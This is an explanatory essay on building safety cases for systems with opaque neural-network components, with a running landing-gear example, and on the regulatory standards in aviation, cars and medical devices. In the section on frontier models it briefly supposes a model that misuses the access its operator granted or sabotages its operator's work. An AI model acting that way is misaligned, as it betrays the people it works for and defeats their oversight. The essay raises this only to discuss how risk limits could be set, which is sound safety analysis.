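# Building safety cases around components whose internals cannot be explained

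## What a safety case is and why an opaque component breaks the usual argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The company that wants to sell or run the system writes the safety case, and a regulator or independent assessor decides whether the argument is sound. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. Car makers now write them for self-driving vehicles, and some AI developers have begun to write them for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

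In many of these newer systems, a key part is a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from thousands to billions of numbers, called weights, that an automatic procedure tuned on examples. Such a network is an opaque component, meaning that nobody can trace its behaviour to human-readable requirements or design. This is a problem for a safety case because the usual argument for software relies on people reading the design.

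### Claims, arguments and evidence

Claims are statements about the system that could turn out true or false. Evidence is whatever a reader can inspect, such as test results, analyses or records from the field. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim, and without it a safety file is a stack of test reports. Take an invented but ordinary piece of avionics, a horn that warns pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. A very small safety case for its software might run:

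- Claim: the horn sounds whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet and any of its three landing-gear legs is not locked down.
- Argument: the code does everything in the requirements and contains nothing else that could silence the horn.
- Evidence: tables linking every line of code to a requirement, and results from tests that ran every line.
- Conditions: this type of aircraft, with a working altimeter and working switches on the gear.

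A real safety case has hundreds of claims arranged in a tree. The people writing it keep splitting the top claim into smaller ones until each branch ends in something a reader can check. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, follows this pattern. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that under the standard, each safety claim needs both evidence and logical reasoning behind it.

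Safety cases developed largely in Britain, in nuclear licensing and the chemical industry. They spread after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that each operator argue for the safety of its own installation instead of working through an inspector's checklist, and offshore safety cases became a legal requirement in 1992. The UN rules for automated driving that governments adopted in June 2026 take a similar approach. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide to the drafts, the manufacturer must show, with documented claims, arguments and evidence, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but there is no fixed set of test procedures.

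### How the argument runs for ordinary software

Aviation has the most fully developed argument for software. It is in DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 and that US and European regulators accept (the European equivalent is ED-12C). Applicants meet a list of objectives rather than write out a safety case. There are 71 objectives at design assurance level (DAL) A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and 26 at level D, where the effect would be minor. The argument is implicit in the list, and the horn is enough to show how it works.

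The usual argument starts by refining a system requirement into code, one step at a time. Suppose the system requirement is that the aircraft shall warn its crew of a wheels-up landing. A software engineer turns this into a high-level requirement that the horn sound within one second if height is below 500 feet and any leg is not locked. The next step is a low-level requirement precise enough to code from. Ten times a second, the software must read the height and the three switches, and turn the horn on if the conditions hold. The code is a single "if" statement. At each step, a reviewer checks that the lower-level text satisfies the one above it. The engineer must declare anything added along the way, such as the ten readings a second, and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

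Traceability is the record of those steps. Reviewers can use it to follow each requirement to the code that implements it, to check that nothing is missing, and to follow each line of code back to a requirement, to find any code that has none.

Engineers then write tests from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the code the tests run. This record is called structural coverage, and the amount required rises with the DAL. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. The horn's "if" has four conditions, the height and the three legs, so it needs one test at level C, two at level B and five at level A. Testing every combination of true and false would take sixteen.

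In DO-178C, coverage serves more to find code that nobody asked for than to measure how thorough the testing was. If a line has not run after engineers have tested every requirement, then a test or a requirement is missing, the line should not be there, or somebody has deliberately switched it off in this configuration.

The argument also relies on an inference that usually goes unstated. The horn's tests might use heights of 499, 500 and 501 feet and a handful of others, yet everyone accepts that it works at 312. This is justified because they can read the code and see that 312 and 499 take the same branch. Reading the design lets them generalize from a few tests to every height.

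This argument supports the conclusion that the software does what its engineers specified and very little else. It doesn't prove that the aircraft is safe, because DO-178C yields no failure rate for the software, and code can correctly implement a bad requirement. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software that worked as specified pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. For a neural network, it is hard to show even that the software does what was specified and little else.

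### What changes when the component is a neural network

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the gear switches with a camera under the belly and a neural network that classifies each picture as "gear down" or "gear not down".

The refinement stops almost at once, because nobody can write the low-level requirement. A person understands "three legs locked down", but nobody can specify which pixel values show it at dusk, in rain, or with mud on the lens. The National Academies report makes the same point about cars, saying it is not clear how to specify that an image contains one. So the developers collect perhaps 50,000 pictures, label each one, and let the training procedure find weights that reproduce the labels. The labelled pictures now stand in for the requirement, but they cover only 50,000 of the about 10^96,330 possible greyscale pictures of 200 by 200 pixels with 256 shades. For all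 the others, the report says, safety depends on assuming a kind of smoothness, where a picture between known pictures gets an answer between the known answers. Some labels will also be wrong, and each wrong label is a wrong requirement with no text above it for a reviewer to check it against.

(Not every network fails here. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from the aircraft industry, describe a function from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact network in place of a heavy calculation. Where a calculation already gives the right answer, engineers can compare the network with it at any input they like, so they still have a proper requirement. Perception has no such calculation to fall back on, which is generally why people used a network in the first place.)

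Traceability is the next part of the argument to fail. Say the gear network has two million weights. None of them can be traced to a particular requirement, because training adjusted them all together to reduce the total error over all the pictures. The code that multiplies and adds is still ordinary code with ordinary requirements. Engineers can also trace the finished model back to its data and training run, which is a large part of what aviation calls learning assurance, and they can link the network as a whole to the requirement as a whole. The US Federal Aviation Administration seems to have something like this last link in mind. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency foresees in its 2024 roadmap that applicants will have to trace an AI system's decisions to requirements. Engineers can do this, at least for inputs somebody has tested.

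Code coverage also fails as evidence, because it becomes trivially easy to achieve. The network's code is a few loops that every picture passes through in full, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. The network's behaviour is determined by its weights, which the coverage tool does not measure.

Engineers could instead count which artificial neurons switch on during testing. But a network with 1,000 on-off neurons has up to 2^1000 patterns of activity, about 10^301, so no one will ever test them all, though many may never occur. A bigger test budget would not fix this. When tests miss a line of ordinary code, an engineer can go back to the requirements with a definite question, but a missed pattern of neurons corresponds to no requirement.

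The inference about 312 feet also fails, because two pictures that look identical to a person can get different answers, and inspecting the weights won't reveal where this happens. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers. The National Academies found in 2025 that the field's accuracy on RobustBench, a public benchmark of deliberately altered images, had not risen much above 70 percent.

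A smaller problem arises when the network moves from the developers' computers to the aircraft. Developers train it on powerful machines, using software that is often unsuitable for avionics, but the aircraft runs it on limited hardware. The two versions can differ slightly, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

### The 2021 statement of concerns

The aviation industry wrote most of this down early. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee of companies, authorities and universities to work out how to certify machine learning. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which EUROCAE issued as ER-022, examines whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems are compatible with the way people develop machine learning.

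The committee summarised three gaps between conventional engineering and machine learning in a set of slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). First, conventional engineering starts from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, whereas machine learning starts from data. Second, people can audit a conventional design, but they cannot directly understand the complex design of a learned model. Third, conventional source code traces to functional requirements, while the low-level design that a machine develops does not trace directly to any functional need. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the committee's conclusion that the traditional methods are not sufficient by themselves to give adequate confidence. Because this conclusion still leaves a role for those methods, the committee set out to add a standard for the learned part and leave the existing standards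 in place around it.

Randomness is not among the three gaps, although people often assume it is the problem. Once training is over and the weights are fixed, the gear network can give the same answer to the same picture every time, and Bezzecchi and colleagues are right to insist that such outputs are not random. EUROCAE's page on the working group, *Artificial Intelligence*, still refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems, which is misleading for the networks that aviation is considering. Repeating a test on such a network will give the same result, but that result is little evidence of how the network will respond to a different picture.

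### Three senses of "cannot be explained"

When engineers say that nobody can explain a network, they may mean any of three things, and it matters which.

They may mean that it has no readable design, so nobody can check its weights against the requirement. This is the sense that defeats refinement, traceability and coverage, and the one that mostly concerned the 2021 committee.

They may mean that nobody can give the reason for a single output, such as which features of a picture led the network to classify it as "gear down". A pilot deciding whether to believe a warning would like to know the reason, and so would an accident investigator. DO-178C has no separate objective for providing it, since with ordinary software people can find the reason by reading the design.

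Or they may mean that nobody can predict what the network will do outside the test conditions, even though the claim covers all flights, not only those tested.

An example from the National Academies report illustrates all three. Researchers found that a system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Nobody could have learned this by reading the system's weights. A heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected an output, might have revealed it in a single photograph. Testing the system on a picture of a bear on grass would also have exposed the error.

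A component can be explainable in one sense but not in another. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a network's answer will not change if the pixels change by less than a set amount. Such a proof lets engineers predict the network's behavior within that limit even though they cannot read its design. According to the National Academies, however, these proofs cover narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks. A heat map offers something like a reason for one output but no guarantee about the next. Human drivers have no readable design either. They can give reasons for their actions, though not always the true ones, and licensing authorities rely on a test and a driving record.

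Of the three, only prediction is essential to a safety case, because the case's top claim is about future use. A readable design provided an easy way to predict what the component would do. Without one, the evidence has to come from data, testing, limits on use and safeguards around the component, and each of these is harder to argue from than an "if" statement that everyone can read.

A frontier model is opaque in all three senses, and in some respects it presents a harder problem than the gear network. Its requirement is vaguer because no set of labelled examples defines a helpful or dangerous answer. Developers usually run it with some randomness, so even repeating the same test can give a different result. It can give a reason for any answer in fluent English, but that reason is another output of the same network and needs its own evidence. The stated conditions of use, which for the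 horn were limited to one type of aircraft, must cover whatever millions of people type.

### The governing documents in December 2026

Regulators and standards bodies in all three sectors have been writing documents to fill the gap. These documents vary considerably in how binding they are, and several are unfinished.

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its automated driving rules on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One vote produced a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a tracker of vehicle rules, lists as number 185. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. A second vote produced a Global Technical Regulation for another group of countries that includes the United States, Canada and China, and each country in that group decides whether to turn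 it into law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN Regulation would take effect in roughly a month, while a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. The later date is more likely because countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation before it enters into force (European Commission, 2025).

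Aviation's new standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is not final. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has its own guidance and a proposed set of rules, which it outlined to Asian and Pacific authorities in September (EASA, 2026).

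The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has finished one of its two main documents on AI. The finished one, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let a manufacturer update an AI-enabled device, within limits agreed in advance, without a new submission each time. The broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers the whole life of a device and is still a draft from January 2025. The FDA listed finishing it as a second-tier goal in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. It has since moved to the top list for fiscal 2027, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), so a final text may come by September 2027.

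For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It complements ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken.

| Document | What it covers | Does it bind? | Status in December 2026 |
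|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (cars) | SOTIF: hazards from limits of performance or gaps in specification | No, voluntary standard | First edition, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | AI elements, chiefly machine learning, in series-production road vehicles | No, voluntary specification | Available since December 2024; ISO lists it for revision |
| UL 4600 (cars and other autonomous products) | What a safety case for an autonomous product should contain | No, voluntary standard | Third edition, 2023 |
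| UN Regulation No. 185 (cars) | Approval of vehicles with automated driving systems | Yes, in countries that apply it | Final text; entry into force expected January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation (cars) | Parallel technical requirements for automated driving systems | No, template for national rules | Final text since June 2026 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (aircraft) | Machine learning that assists people or works with them under their oversight | No, guidance; EASA draws on it for conditions in individual projects | Available since March 2024 |
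| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (aircraft) | Next version of the same guidance | No | Proposal of 3 June 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (aircraft) | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act | Not as a proposal | Proposal of 10 November 2025 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (aircraft) | Development of systems with supervised, non-adaptive machine learning, up to DAL C | No, industry standard that regulators may later recognise | Draft; target 31 December 2026 |
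| FDA change-control guidance (medical devices) | Predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices | No, recommendations | Final; current version dated August 2025 |
| FDA lifecycle guidance (medical devices) | Marketing submissions and risk management over a device's life | No, recommendations | Draft since January 2025 |

Only one of the eleven documents is directly binding, and none was written for frontier models. The draft ED-324 excludes models that keep learning in service and leaves reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to a later issue. Work on general-purpose models is at the stage of asking questions. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments on how to assess their risks. EASA put large language models on the agenda of its AI conference the following month.

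## Deciding how much safety may depend on the component

Anyone writing a safety case must first decide how much risk is acceptable and how much the case may rely on the opaque component to keep risk below that level. Engineers have established ways of making the first decision, which they faced long before neural networks were in use. The three sectors disagree about the second.

### Four ways to set an acceptable risk

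An acceptance criterion is the level of risk below which a system counts as safe enough. Under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard for cars, a manufacturer may state it in words or in numbers. For criteria in numbers, Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, finds that the standard mentions four principles:

- At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*): a driverless metro line may kill no more people per million journeys than the line with drivers that it replaces.
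- Positive risk balance: automatic braking passes if it prevents 100 injuries a year and causes five by braking for shadows.
- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): a manufacturer must fit a £100 sensor to 10,000 cars if that would save one life, because £1 million is less than the roughly £2 million at which the British government values a prevented death.
- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM): older children have the lowest death rate of any age group, about 20 per 100,000 a year, and a new technology may add at most a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year.

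These tests can lead to very different conclusions. Road crashes kill about 40,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States each year, or 12 per 100,000. If automated cars replaced every human driver and were exactly as safe, they would pass the first test but exceed the limit in the last by a factor of twelve.

None of the four refers to how the system works inside. ISO and IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, describes them as independent of technology. So a manufacturer has to achieve the same record whether or not the component's internals can be explained. But an opaque component's record is harder to predict, which is a reason to let less of the system's safety depend on it.

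### From the whole vehicle to one component

The four principles apply to a whole car or railway, so somebody has to work out what they imply for a single network. For cars whose drivers may stop watching the road, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's risk figure down into performance figures for its components. But according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard is vague about how to do this.

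One of Putze's examples shows how to calculate this. A truck has sheets of ice on its roof, and the network in the car behind fails to recognise them, so the car keeps its usual distance. This injures someone only if the ice comes off and hits the car. To use invented numbers, say the manufacturer will accept one injury from this cause per 100 million hours of driving. The car follows an icy truck once in 1,000 hours, the ice comes off on one such occasion in 500, and half of those falls injure somebody. A car that never recognised ice would then injure someone once per million hours. That is 100 times too often, so the network may miss at most one icy truck in 100.

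Now suppose the engineers add an ordinary rule to keep a long gap behind every truck in freezing weather. It needs only a thermometer and a radar that can pick out trucks. If the rule prevents nine in ten of the injuries that the network's misses would otherwise cause, the network may miss one icy truck in ten. The acceptance criterion is the same as before, but less of it rests on the opaque component. (The factor of ten is real only if the rule doesn't tend to fail on the same occasions as the network.)

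### Aviation's ladder

Aviation has a fixed scheme for deciding how much safety may depend on a component. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and grade each failure by its worst likely effect. The grade determines both the tolerated failure rate and the design assurance level. For large passenger aircraft, the scale is as follows.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | DAL | Tolerated rate per flight hour | What that means for 500 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
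|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 1 in 1 billion | Once in about 670 years |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too stretched to cope reliably | B | 1 in 10 million | Once in about 7 years |
| Major | Some injuries, or a much heavier workload for the crew | C | 1 in 100,000 | 15 times a year |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | D | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 times a year |
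| No safety effect | None | E | No limit | No limit |

The rate applies to the failure condition. Engineers can calculate how often worn parts and broken wires will cause it, but DO-178C gives no failure rate for software, so they use the development assurance level (DAL) instead. The rarer a failure has to be, the more rigorously engineers must develop any software that could cause it.

This substitution assumes that more rigour leads to fewer dangerous errors. Decades of experience in service support that assumption for ordinary code, but very little supports it for learned models, which is the main reason for the cap.

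### The cap at DAL C

Under the August 2025 draft of ED-324/ARP6983, aviation's upcoming standard for machine learning, engineers still begin with the usual hazard assessment. They cannot use the standard if that assessment requires a development assurance level (DAL) stricter than C. The equivalent limits for ground systems such as air traffic control are assurance level (AL) 3 and software assurance level (SWAL) 2, on scales where 1 is the strictest. The draft also covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. SAE International and EUROCAE present these limits as a guard against "novelty uncertainties".

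EASA's 2024 concept paper gives more specific reasons. There is little operating experience with the guidance, and nobody has yet settled how an applicant could show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. EASA will therefore accept no learned components at DAL A or B for now. For ground systems, it is stricter than the draft standard and also excludes AL 3 and SWAL 2. It limits models trained without labels to DAL D or lower.

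In conventional avionics, engineers can sometimes develop a part to a lower assurance level than its function would demand, because an independent part backs it up. EASA does not allow this for items inside a learned component, though it says it will revisit the restriction with experience.

The cap allows a network that watches the landing gear through a camera if engineers judge that a missed warning would be a major failure, but not if they judge it hazardous. On an airliner, the cap rules out a network as the sole means of finding the runway in fog, or as the only thing keeping an aircraft with no pilot away from other traffic. Reinforcement learning has to wait for a later issue. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target for a first analysis of what reinforcement learning would need.

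The same DAL can mean something quite different on a small aircraft. For the lightest single-engine aeroplanes, FAA guidance allows one catastrophic failure per million hours and accepts DAL C software even for functions that could cause one. The cap therefore still allows learned models in some functions whose failure could kill somebody. It excludes them only where the authorities want more assurance than DAL C provides, which in practice depends a lot on how many people are on board.

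I think the cap is defensible mostly because of the numbers in the fourth column.

A manufacturer can hope to observe a failure that happens once in 100,000 hours, but nobody can fly a billion hours of tests. Up to DAL C, testing can therefore at least partly make up for the lack of a safety argument based on the component's design. At DAL A, almost nothing would support the safety claim if the design could not be read.

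### How much authority the human keeps

EASA also grades AI systems by who decides and who acts, on a scale separate from the DAL. At Level 1 the system informs or advises, and a person makes every decision and takes every action. At Level 2 the system can choose and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees all of it and can override it. At Level 3 the system has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or nobody involved (3B). A gear network that warns the pilot is at Level 1. It would be at Level 2 if it lowered the wheels itself and the pilot could stop it, and at Level 3 if there were no pilot on board.

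The 2024 paper gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. The version that EASA (2026) released for comment in June also covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning. Binding rules are further off. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency had yet to respond to comments on its first proposal and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

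A system with a low AI level may still need a high DAL. A system that only advises can still kill people if it shows the runway in the wrong place when the crew are in cloud and have no other way to check. EASA told Asian and Pacific authorities in September that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because operators may trust a system too much or too little. In TR 5469's example of too little trust, a driver takes over from a cautious automated car without realising there is black ice on the road.

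How much safety may depend on a component is decided by whether the person using its output can check it against something else. EASA applies this idea to software tools that aviation companies use. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but a tool whose output people rely on unchecked should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

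### Grading the technology and its use

TR 5469 covers industrial safety systems in general and combines two gradings. One grading is based on how far engineers can assure the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. No known methods are enough for Class III. A component can contain more than one class. For example, the code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

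The other grading is by use. The examples here adapt the landing-gear horn.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can make decisions automatically | The network sounds the horn |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, cannot make decisions automatically | The network checks the gear switches for faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model writes the horn's code |
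| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A model writes code for a screen that shows the gear |
| C | Outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | The network reminds pilots early, so the horn sounds less often |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | The network stores pictures for mechanics on its own computer |

Class I technology can be used at any level, and so can Class II if engineers add suitable requirements. For Class III, according to the 2024 report, there is no known set of adequate methods at any level from A1 to C. At level D, technology of any class can be used, even a model that keeps learning, because safety doesn't depend on it.

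The scheme is useful, but the distinction between Classes II and III is somewhat circular. The class depends on whether extra methods can close the gap for a particular network, and the network's safety case has to establish that. Engineers may therefore not know the class until they have tried to build the safety case.

Usage levels are also easy to understate. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread so that operators can respond. Its designers assign it to level D because an independent emergency shutdown runs on conventional logic. But operators who act on the predictions will change how often the plant needs that shutdown, though the shutdown itself may well be unaffected. TR 5469 gives such a change in the demand on a safety system as an example of level C.

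A successor, TS 22440, will turn this descriptive material into requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists a first part, which is meant to be used alongside existing safety standards. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute.

### Why cars and medical devices have no such cap

Driverless cars already carry passengers in several American cities and rely on learned perception to avoid killing people. ISO 26262, the car standard for faults, has its own scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A up to D. Engineers set the level according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains.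 *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) gives perception for autonomous driving as an example of ASIL D, the highest level. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car standards to AI without setting a ceiling like aviation's.

Medical regulators instead ask whether a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. Often the software only flags a suspicious scan and a clinician decides. But in 2018 the FDA authorised a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a clinician reading the images. In its trial, the system missed about one in eight patients who had the disease. No aviation authority would accept that miss rate for a warning system, but the FDA's decision was reasonable because many people with diabetes get no eye examination at all, the disease usually develops slowly, and the next screening gives another chance to catch it.

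The best reason for treating cars differently from airliners is that driverless cars would replace human drivers, and about 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. No conventional program recognises pedestrians well enough, so a cap like aviation's would amount to a ban on driverless cars. Airliners already have conventional equipment and two trained pilots, so a delay in adding neural networks to them causes few deaths, if any.

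People also point out that a car can stop and an aircraft cannot, but stopping helps only when the car has detected a problem. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian will not trigger the brakes. The smaller number of deaths in each crash is a better argument, and aviation accepts a version of it for light aircraft. It is weaker for a large fleet, where thousands of cars run the same weights and may all make the same mistake on a foggy morning.

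Some of the difference comes from regulation rather than engineering. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles and no federal agency approves a design before sale, so nobody could impose a cap in advance. An aircraft manufacturer needs the aviation authority's approval first. The absence of a cap for cars is therefore poor evidence that experts have examined learned perception and found it fit for ASIL D.

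### What the criterion would be for a frontier model

A frontier model falls outside aviation's draft standard because developers train it largely on unlabelled text and then by reinforcement, and the standard covers neither method. Under TR 5469 the model is almost certainly Class III, so safety could not depend on it at all. That restriction is workable for a chatbot that drafts letters in a factory office. It is less helpful when the model is itself the source of the danger, for instance because it could help somebody make a weapon or could misuse the access its operator has given it.

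The same model can also fail in ways that differ in severity. It might give one user bad tax advice, another a dangerous drug dose, and a third real help towards making a pathogen. Aviation's method would assign these failures to different severity levels, each with its own tolerated rate. Grading failures this way carries over well, but setting the rates is difficult.

For some uses, a developer could set the standard from a human baseline, such as requiring the model to answer questions about drug doses at least as well as pharmacists do. For help with a pathogen, the nearest baseline is what the person asking could do with a search engine and a library, which is hard to measure and may not be an acceptable level of risk. A model that sabotages its operator's work might be compared with a disloyal employee, but the model could be working in far more places at once than any employee.

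The other criteria don't solve this problem either. A positive risk balance would weigh medical advances against a small chance of disaster, and the result would depend mostly on a guess about that chance. ALARP needs no baseline, but it needs an estimate of how much each safeguard reduces the risk. British regulators also pair it with an upper limit on risk that may not be exceeded to save money, and frontier AI has no agreed limit of that kind.

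MEM does set a numerical limit, but a criterion designed for railways can work badly when applied to other technologies. A technology with a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth would pass, because it would add exactly one in 100,000 to each person's annual risk. The expected toll would be about 80,000 deaths a year. Railway engineers apply a stricter limit to accidents that kill many people at once, and a version for frontier models would have to be stricter still.

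Aviation measures failure rates per flight hour, but models have no obvious equivalent, so the unit is still unsettled. Aviation tolerates one major failure per 100,000 flight hours. If a service that answers a billion requests a day caused one serious injury per 100,000 answers, it would injure 10,000 people a day. At one per billion, it would injure one person a day. Counting by request makes sense for common, limited harms like a wrong drug dose. For a catastrophe, it would be better to state the probability per year across all users and copies of the model.

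No regulator has set such a figure for AI. Developers have mostly published capability thresholds, which determine when they will add safeguards but not how much risk may remain afterwards. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must define and justify their own acceptance criteria. In aviation, by contrast, the authorities set the failure rate that airliner manufacturers work to.

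## Defining the conditions of use

An acceptance criterion limits how often a system may cause harm, but the limit means little unless the conditions of use are specified. Suppose three airlines monitor landing gear using a network with the same weights, which misses one raised wheel in 10,000 by day and one in 50 at night. The overall miss rate is about one in 480 for an airline that makes a tenth of its landings at night, about one in 3,300 for one that makes a hundredth of its landings at night, and one in 10,000 for one that never flies at night.

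Safety case writers have to define the situations their claims cover before they collect evidence. They do this with an operational design domain (ODD). ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines an ODD as the specific conditions for which a driving automation system is designed, and clarifies in a note that "designed" here means "specified".

An operational design domain (ODD) matters more for an opaque component than for ordinary code, because the safety evidence covers only that domain and nobody can read the design to predict how the component will behave outside it. In September, EASA told Asian and Pacific authorities that assurance means evidence that a system performs safely "within its declared operational domain". It also suggested they ask applicants what the system should not be used for.

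### Writing the domain down

The manufacturer of a car that drives itself on motorways might write something like this (the numbers are invented).

| Attribute | Inside the domain | How the car can check |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Motorways with a central barrier | Satellite position and a map |
| Speed | Up to 130 km/h | Wheel sensors |
| Weather | Above 3°C, no more than moderate rain | Thermometer, rain sensor |
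| Visibility | At least 150 m at 130 km/h, at least 70 m at 80 km/h | Cameras and laser scanner |
| Light | Day, or night with working headlamps | Light sensor, lamp circuit |
| The car itself | All sensors clean and working | Self-tests |

The last row belongs there because ISO counts the system's own state, including its computing power and what its sensors can perceive, as part of the ODD.

The limit in the visibility row depends on speed. A car that reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 145 metres to stop from 130 km/h and 63 metres from 80 km/h. If the manufacturer listed speeds up to 130 km/h and visibility down to 70 metres as two separate ranges, the domain would include driving at 130 km/h with 70 metres of visibility, where the car could not stop in time for an obstacle that had just come into view.

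In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper asks for two descriptions. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) covers only the learned component. Car makers use "ODD" for the whole vehicle, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) warns about the conflicting definitions. The component's ODD needs more detail because the gear network receives pictures, and weather affects its input only by changing the picture. Where the system's list has "rain" and "turbulence", the component's list adds brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The applicant traces each of these to a corresponding entry in the system's list, where one exists.

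The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's. If the aircraft lands at night but the network performs well enough only by day, engineers can limit the network to daylight, but something else, such as the old gear switches, must then sound the horn after dark. Occasionally a component's range is wider because that improves its performance. For example, developers might train the network on pictures darker than any it will receive in use so that it performs better at dusk.

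EASA sets these objectives but leaves applicants to find a method. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose one. Engineers describe who will use the system and how, write the operational domain as a table, and break the system down into functions. From this they derive the component's ODD, with a range and a distribution for each parameter. The distributions are necessary because two airlines can both fly "day and night" but in different proportions, and so get very different error rates from the same network.

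The team tried the method on a collision-avoidance system in which neural networks compress a huge table of advice to pilots. The method produced a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same application. A more detailed list may still be incomplete, and collision avoidance is a favourable case because it works with quantities like distance and speed. Giving a range for mud on a lens is much harder. EASA accepts that some parameters, especially in computer vision, will have to be defined by meaning, and it expects experts to review whether the list is correct and complete.

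A medical device's conditions of use are set out in its intended use, which covers the medical condition, the patients, the user and the compatible equipment. For example, the FDA authorised an eye-screening system for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, and for use with one model of camera. Pregnant patients were excluded because the disease can worsen quickly during pregnancy. The intended use limits what the manufacturer may claim, but it generally doesn't stop an American doctor from using the device on other patients.

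### From insufficiency to harm

Once the domain is fixed, engineers look for what could go wrong inside it. ISO 21448 gives them a chain of causes to trace, starting with a functional insufficiency. This is either a performance limit, such as a camera with too short a range, or a gap in the specification, such as a rare road sign that nobody included. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. The vehicle then behaves hazardously, which creates a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Whether anybody gets hurt depends on what else is happening and whether someone can regain control.

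Putze illustrates this chain with the icy truck. In the example's second branch, the car reacts to the falling ice and makes the situation worse.

| Step | The car follows too closely | The car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | Poor recognition of the load on the truck ahead | Inadequate manoeuvre for avoiding a falling load |
| Triggering condition | Plates of ice are lying on the truck | Plates of ice fall off the truck |
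| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not adjust its distance | The car makes an evasive manoeuvre |
| Hazard | The gap is too short | The manoeuvre is wrong for the situation, or the car swerves dangerously |
| Scenario that allows harm | The ice falls | A vehicle is in the next lane, or the road is icy and has no central barrier |
| Harm | The ice hits the car and injures people | A side collision, a rollover or a crash with oncoming traffic |

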